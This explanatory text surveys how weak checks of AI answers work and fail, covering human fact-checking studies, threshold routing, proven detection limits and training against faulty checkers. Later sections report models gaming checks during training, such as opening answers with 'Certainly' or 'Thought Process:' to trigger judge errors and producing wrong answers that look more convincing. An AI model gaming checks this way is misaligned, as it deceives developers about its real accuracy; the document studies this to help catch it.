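The reanalysis found that on general-knowledge questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. This fits the simpler explanation, but people may also have talked longer about harder questions. On questions about long stories that nobody had time to read in full, conversation length made no significant difference.

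Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them talk to GPT-3.5. A random half also saw the model's arguments for both answers. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. The participants who didn't see the arguments did worse, at 69%. Those who saw them were right 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone.

In the main experiment, people had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. They read an answer by GPT-4 and then researched it online. Half of them also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written that could help them check its claims.

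The list gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They caution that their results apply only to these simple kinds of help. The models were also old.

### Sending uncertain answers to a better checker

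A weak checker can still be useful if it doesn't have to decide every case. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, combine a cheap check, such as a score from a language model, with a costly one, such as an expert's review. The cheap check gives each answer a score *w* from 0 to 1, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

1. If the score is above the upper threshold, accept the answer.
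2. If it is below the lower threshold, reject the answer.
3. If it is in between, use the costly check.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a rule of this form makes the best possible use of the score if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Suppose the costly check counts as a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer as a loss of 10, and rejecting a correct one as a loss of 5. For an answer with score *w*, the expected loss is 10(1 − *w*) from accepting it and 5*w* from rejecting it. Accepting has an expected loss below 1 when *w* is above 0.9, and rejecting does when *w* is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.9, the costly check has the lowest expected loss.

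Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 70% of answers are right, a checker that scores every answer 0.7 is calibrated, but its scores don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The more demanding check then has to do all of that sorting. A useful checker is calibrated and also gives many scores close to 0 or 1.

Users may not know whether the scores are calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues developed a method that adjusts the thresholds during use. The user chooses what share of wrong answers the weak check may accept on its own, say 15%. When the strong check finds a wrong answer that scored above the upper threshold, the software raises that threshold by 0.85 of a step. When it finds a wrong answer that scored below the threshold, the software lowers the threshold by 0.15 of a step. These movements balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the threshold. The lower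 threshold works the same way with correct answers.

The software must also send a random sample of the high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the strong check. Otherwise it would never detect errors in answers that the weak check accepted with high scores. If it samples 5% of them, each sampled answer counts 20 times, to represent those it didn't sample. With enough answers, both error rates then have a high probability of staying close to the user's limits, however bad the weak check is.

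In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, a language model proposed one digit at a time. In this table, the error limit applies to both wrong digits accepted and correct digits rejected:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Two thresholds, 20% error limit | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Two thresholds, 5% error limit | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Two thresholds, 1% error limit | 43.1% | 2.87 |
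| Costly check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With a 1% limit, the method solved almost as many puzzles as constant checking with about half as many resource-intensive checks. It avoided a smaller share of these checks on the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were less decisive. It got 60% of those problems right with 2 such checks per problem, while constant checking got 63.5% right with 2.8.

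The cheap check would save very little if it scored wrong answers as highly as correct ones. With a 5% limit on each kind of error, the software could then accept only the top-scoring 5% of answers and reject only the bottom 5%, leaving 90% for the costly check.

The limits also apply only on average. Because the thresholds depend only on the score, errors could be concentrated in one kind of question, such as geometry, while the overall error rate stayed within the limit.

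The guarantee also assumes that the strong check's verdict is correct. An expert or a program that applies the rules of Sudoku can supply the competence that the weak check lacks. But if the strong check were a person researching surgery online, the software would keep the weak check consistent with that person's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

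## Proven limits of checking by plausibility

Suppose two psychology articles each report a mean of 5.18 from 28 people. In one article the mean is right, and in the other it is a typing error for 3.00. The GRIM test accepts both. No checker that sees only the mean and the sample size can tell them apart, because it has the same information in both cases. It can accept both, reject both or decide at random, but it can't reject the wrong mean more often than the right one.

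Right and wrong answers usually look somewhat different on average, and the size of the difference limits how good a check can be. Suppose a clerk judges references only by how complete they are:

| Details missing | Correct references | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% |
| One | 25% | 30% |
| Several | 5% | 20% |

If the clerk rejects every reference that is missing any detail, the detection rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 30%, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the clerk rejects only references missing several details, the rates are 20% and 5%, a difference of 15 points. No rule based on completeness gives a difference above 20 points.

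To see why, let *W*(*x*) be the share of wrong answers that look like *x* to the checker, and *R*(*x*) the share of right answers that do. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |*W*(*x*) − *R*(*x*)|,

which is ½(0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20 for the references. If the checker rejects answers that look like *x* with probability *φ*(*x*), its detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* satisfy

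*d* − *f* = Σ *φ*(*x*)(*W*(*x*) − *R*(*x*)) ≤ TV.

The sum is largest, and equals TV, when the checker rejects exactly those answers whose appearance is more common among wrong answers than right ones. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) states the equivalent result that the lowest possible sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate is 1 − TV. For the clerk, that minimum is 80%, so to catch 90% of the invented references, the clerk would have to reject at least 70% of the correct ones.

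*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes how this bound applies to software that tries to recognise AI-written essays. As models write more like people, the distance shrinks towards zero, and so does the largest possible difference between the two rates.

A checker can do much better with many independent samples from the same source. Suppose one person supplied 100 references and either copied them all from a library or invented them all. The clerk should expect about 30 incomplete references if they were copied and 50 if they were invented. If the clerk judges them invented when more than 40 are incomplete, and copied otherwise, the clerk will be right at least about 97% of the time. Asking a language model the same question 100 times doesn't give the same benefit if the model makes a self-consistent error, giving the same wrong answer each time.

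### What the checker takes from an answer

An answer can contain more information than the checker uses, and task competence helps by letting the checker use more of it. The line "17 × 23 = 401" is enough to reveal an error to someone who can multiply, since the correct product is 391. A checker that only counts digits can't tell 401 from 391. The bound strictly limits which errors that checker can catch, but it places no limit on someone who can multiply.

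A low detection rate may mean that the checker is checking the wrong things. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, along with checks that should raise an alarm if the program stopped working. The researchers then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action does in a game. In four of the five kinds of task, the agents' checks missed half or more of the resulting failures.

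In the arcade game Seaquest, the checks that OpenAI's Codex wrote missed 52% of the failures. Using the same records, a one-line rule that raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half its usual level missed only 7%. Most of the misses also disappeared when the researchers added checks on 32 relations between recorded quantities, even relations chosen at random, so the records already contained the evidence needed to catch those failures.

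Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a fault that no efficient test will detect.

### Learning from true statements alone

A checker might try to learn what false statements look like by studying true ones. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, worked out when this can succeed. They describe it as a game between a detector and an opponent:

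1. The detector has a list of sets of statements, which may be infinitely long. The opponent secretly picks one set as the truth.
2. The opponent shows the detector true statements one at a time. The order is up to the opponent, who may repeat statements but must eventually show every true one.
3. After each statement, the detector may look up whether particular statements belong to particular sets on the list, and whether the language model would produce them.
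4. The detector then gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates, which here means that it produces at least one false statement.

The detector succeeds if it gives only finitely many wrong verdicts, whatever the opponent and the model do. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed exactly when a learner shown the same statements could identify the true set after only finitely many wrong guesses.

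One half of the proof is straightforward. Once the learner has settled on the true set, the detector can go through all possible statements, and it will reach any that the model produces but the set doesn't contain.

The other half turns a detector into a learner. The learner crosses out any set that lacks a statement it has already seen. This never eliminates a set that contains all the true statements and some false ones, so the learner also runs the detector on each remaining set, as if the set were a language model's output, and crosses out any set the detector flags as hallucinating. Eventually, the first set left on the list is the true one.

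Identification is often impossible. Suppose the list contains {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, as well as the set of all positive whole numbers, and the model outputs every positive whole number. The model hallucinates if the true set is finite, but not if it is infinite.

The opponent starts by showing 1 again and again. If this continued forever, the truth would be {1}, so a successful detector must at some point report that the model hallucinates. The opponent then shows 2 until the detector reports this again, which it must eventually do in case the truth is {1, 2}. The opponent does the same with 3, then 4, and so on forever. Every whole number eventually appears, so the truth is the infinite set and the model doesn't hallucinate. The detector has therefore been wrong at least once for every number.

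The difficulty disappears if the detector's designer knows that the true set is finite. The learner can then guess that the set ends at the largest number seen so far, and this guess is wrong only until the set's largest number appears. If the infinite set is also on the list, no finite collection of examples can rule out all the smaller sets, because any such collection has a largest member *m* and fits inside {1, …, *m*}. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) gives the general condition, which Dana Angluin found in 1980. Each set needs a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that doesn't fit inside any smaller set on the list, which the infinite set lacks. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have a related problem, since familiar examples alone don't show where the familiar region ends.

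Few lists meet Angluin's condition. It fails even for the list of all regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) explains that this branch of theory began as a model of how children learn a language mostly from valid sentences. In the model, as in the detection game, nobody tells the learner whether a guess is right.

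Producing new true statements can be easier than checking a model in this setting. Karbasi and colleagues cite a proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that an algorithm can always learn to produce such statements, provided each set on the list is infinite. The algorithm can limit itself to a subset of the true statements, while a detector has to judge everything the model produces.

### Why labelled false statements help

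Karbasi and colleagues prove that a simple detector succeeds for every list if the opponent must eventually show every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector reports a hallucination once it sees that a statement the model produces is labelled false, and otherwise reports none.

In the example with whole numbers, if the truth is {1, 2, 3}, the number 4 will eventually appear with the label "false". The model produces 4, so the detector catches the hallucination. If the truth is the infinite set, no number gets that label, and the detector's verdict is correct from the start. But the detector can never confirm that the model is free of hallucinations, just as a monitor can't confirm that a rule is satisfied while a later event could still break it.

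Detection here depends almost entirely on the labels. Somebody has to know that 4 is false, and the proof assumes that somebody will eventually label every false statement. Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. But real labels cover only a small share of the false statements a model might produce, so a real detector has to generalise from them, and the theorem doesn't show how well that works.

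The impossibility result also assumes an idealised setting, in which the detector has unlimited time and computing power, the examples contain no errors, and every statement is clearly true or false. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these assumptions favour the detector, so detection should be even harder in practice. They also expect the result to hold when the examples arrive at random instead of in an order chosen by an opponent.

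But the standard for success is much stricter than most users need. A model that produces a million true statements and one false one counts as hallucinating, and the detector must eventually get this right for every set on the list. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches 90% of a model's false statements with few false alarms, which would be very useful. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether a detector could tell when the share of false statements exceeds some limit.

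A checker can also test whether an answer is supported, which is easier than testing whether it is true. Karpowicz (2025) draws this distinction in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. Someone must first choose a set of trusted documents. The checker can then test whether an answer goes beyond what they entail, and Karpowicz proves that under certain conditions a program can always complete this test. But the test can reject a true answer that the documents don't support, or accept a false one if the documents are wrong.

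### Trying again until an answer passes

People often use a checker to decide when a language model should stop trying. The model keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one. If the checker misses some errors, extra attempts can't raise accuracy above a certain limit.

Suppose a share *p* of the model's attempts at a question is right, and the check passes right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*. In the earlier terms, *a* is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, and *b* is the miss rate. A single attempt produces a right answer that passes with probability *pa*, and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − *p*)*b*. Otherwise the model starts again from the same position. The accuracy of the answer that finally passes is therefore

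*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With *p* = 0.1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, this is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.18), or 36%, whether the limit on attempts is ten or ten million. A larger limit only makes it more likely that something passes. The ceiling depends strongly on the miss rate:

| Wrong answers that pass | Highest accuracy when 10% of attempts are right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 36% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0% | 100% |

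The last row shows why repeated attempts work so well with a sound proof checker. A model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts can keep trying until the checker accepts one.

Lu and colleagues tested this reasoning on 144 pairings of solver and checker, with up to ten attempts per problem. The gains predicted from the checker's error rates correlated with the actual gains, more strongly with ten attempts than with three.

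The formula applies to one question at a time. When questions differ in difficulty, more attempts can make the accepted answers less accurate. Suppose 90% of attempts are right on half of the questions and 1% on the other half, and the check again passes every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. For every 100 questions, the results are:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
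| One attempt | 45.5 | 10.9 | 43.6 |
| Unlimited attempts | 51.3 | 48.7 | 0 |

The extra attempts add about 6 right answers and 38 wrong ones. Easy questions mostly pass on the first attempt, so the later attempts go to hard questions, where most passing answers are wrong.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in programming. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a standard set of problems, and used its short test suites as the check. They then used much larger test suites to find which of the passing programs were wrong. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the short suite contained no decimals.

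Among programs that passed the check, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Several of these models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models compared. If the harm was large enough, it was better not to try at all. These models are old, but repeated attempts have an accuracy ceiling for any model whose wrong answers sometimes pass.

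### Training a model against a weak check

Developers also use checks to train models. The model produces several answers, the check scores them, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. This can exceed the ceiling on retrying, because each round of training changes *p*.

If training makes the model's answers match the accepted answers of the previous round, then with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the ratio of right to wrong answers grows fivefold each round. Starting from 10%, accuracy rises to 36%, then 74%, then 93%.

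That calculation assumes that every wrong answer has the same 20% chance of passing. Suppose instead that one kind of wrong answer always passes and the others never do. At the start, 10% of answers are right, 18% are wrong but pass, and 72% are wrong and fail. The miss rate is again 20%:

| Rounds of training | Accuracy if misses are random | Accuracy if the same kind always passes |
|---|---|---|
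| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 74% | 36% |
| 3 | 93% | 36% |

After one round of training, every remaining wrong answer passes the check, so its detection rate has fallen from 80% to zero and further training achieves nothing.

For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar result for a training method widely used for language models. Accuracy rises towards 100% if the check passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and falls towards zero if it passes wrong answers more often. If the two rates are equal, accuracy drifts.

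In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added either random or systematic errors to a perfect checker. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed final accuracy. The results were much worse with a systematic error that made the checker accept every answer containing a particular word.

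The model learned to start its answers with "Certainly" when that was the word used, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", it learned to write computer code followed by a made-up result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when the miss rate was very low at the start, so measuring the miss rate before training would have given little warning.

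Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty checks in training and concluded that how often a check errs matters less than whether a model can learn to trigger the error. In one of the studies, a language model judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. After training, 94% of the outputs from the model trained against it consisted of "Thought Process:".

### Errors that become more convincing

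The wrong answers that pass need not contain such an obvious trick. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own judgements of its answers. The model had to answer without first reasoning in writing, which kept its accuracy low. These are the results for the judge before and after training:

| | Before | After |
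|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 65% | 91% |
| Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | 31 points | 6 points |

The judge accepted 94% of all answers after training, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The new errors also got past other judges. A Qwen3 model 3.5 times as large accepted 77% of the wrong answers, and 55% passed even when judges from three model families all had to agree. Training against all three judges together made the problem worse, because the model learned to satisfy them all. Zhou's explanation assumes that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If training makes the wrong answers look more plausible, no vote among such judges can reliably reject them.

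The errors were still detectable. When Zhou made the original judge write down its own answer before comparing, the judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. When it was only told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72%. A judge that writes its own answer is solving the problem rather than checking plausibility, so the method works only if the judge can solve the problem. On a programming task, the instruction to write a solution first made the smallest judge less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

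The size of the effect depends on how often the model is wrong. The judge's pass rate exceeds the model's accuracy by

(1 − *p*)*b* − *p*(1 − *a*),

which can't be more than 1 − *p*. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the difference after training was only 9 to 13 points, compared with 74 points in the main experiment.

Training against a check that passes some wrong answers doesn't always harm the model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small programming model on 250 tasks, once with about three tests per task and once with about 100 different ones. The smaller test suites inflated the model's score by 8.4 percentage points, and about half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. But on new tasks the two versions differed by 0.2 points, and the results ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75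 points. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training.

A likely reason is that the model had no general trick to learn. Each short test suite accepted different wrong programs, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and only 400 training steps, so the result doesn't show what a stronger model would find with more training. Gupta and Joshi describe an attacker that repeatedly revised its attempts and got a known-wrong fix past the tests in 28.5% of the software tasks sampled.

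Developers can look for such weaknesses before training. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained model and counted how many passed the short suites but failed the longer ones. These counts predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). Zhou's experiment shows why developers should also measure the miss rate during training, on questions with known answers that neither the judge nor the training uses. A developer who watched only the judge's pass rate would have seen it rise from 72% to 94% and concluded that the model was learning mathematics.
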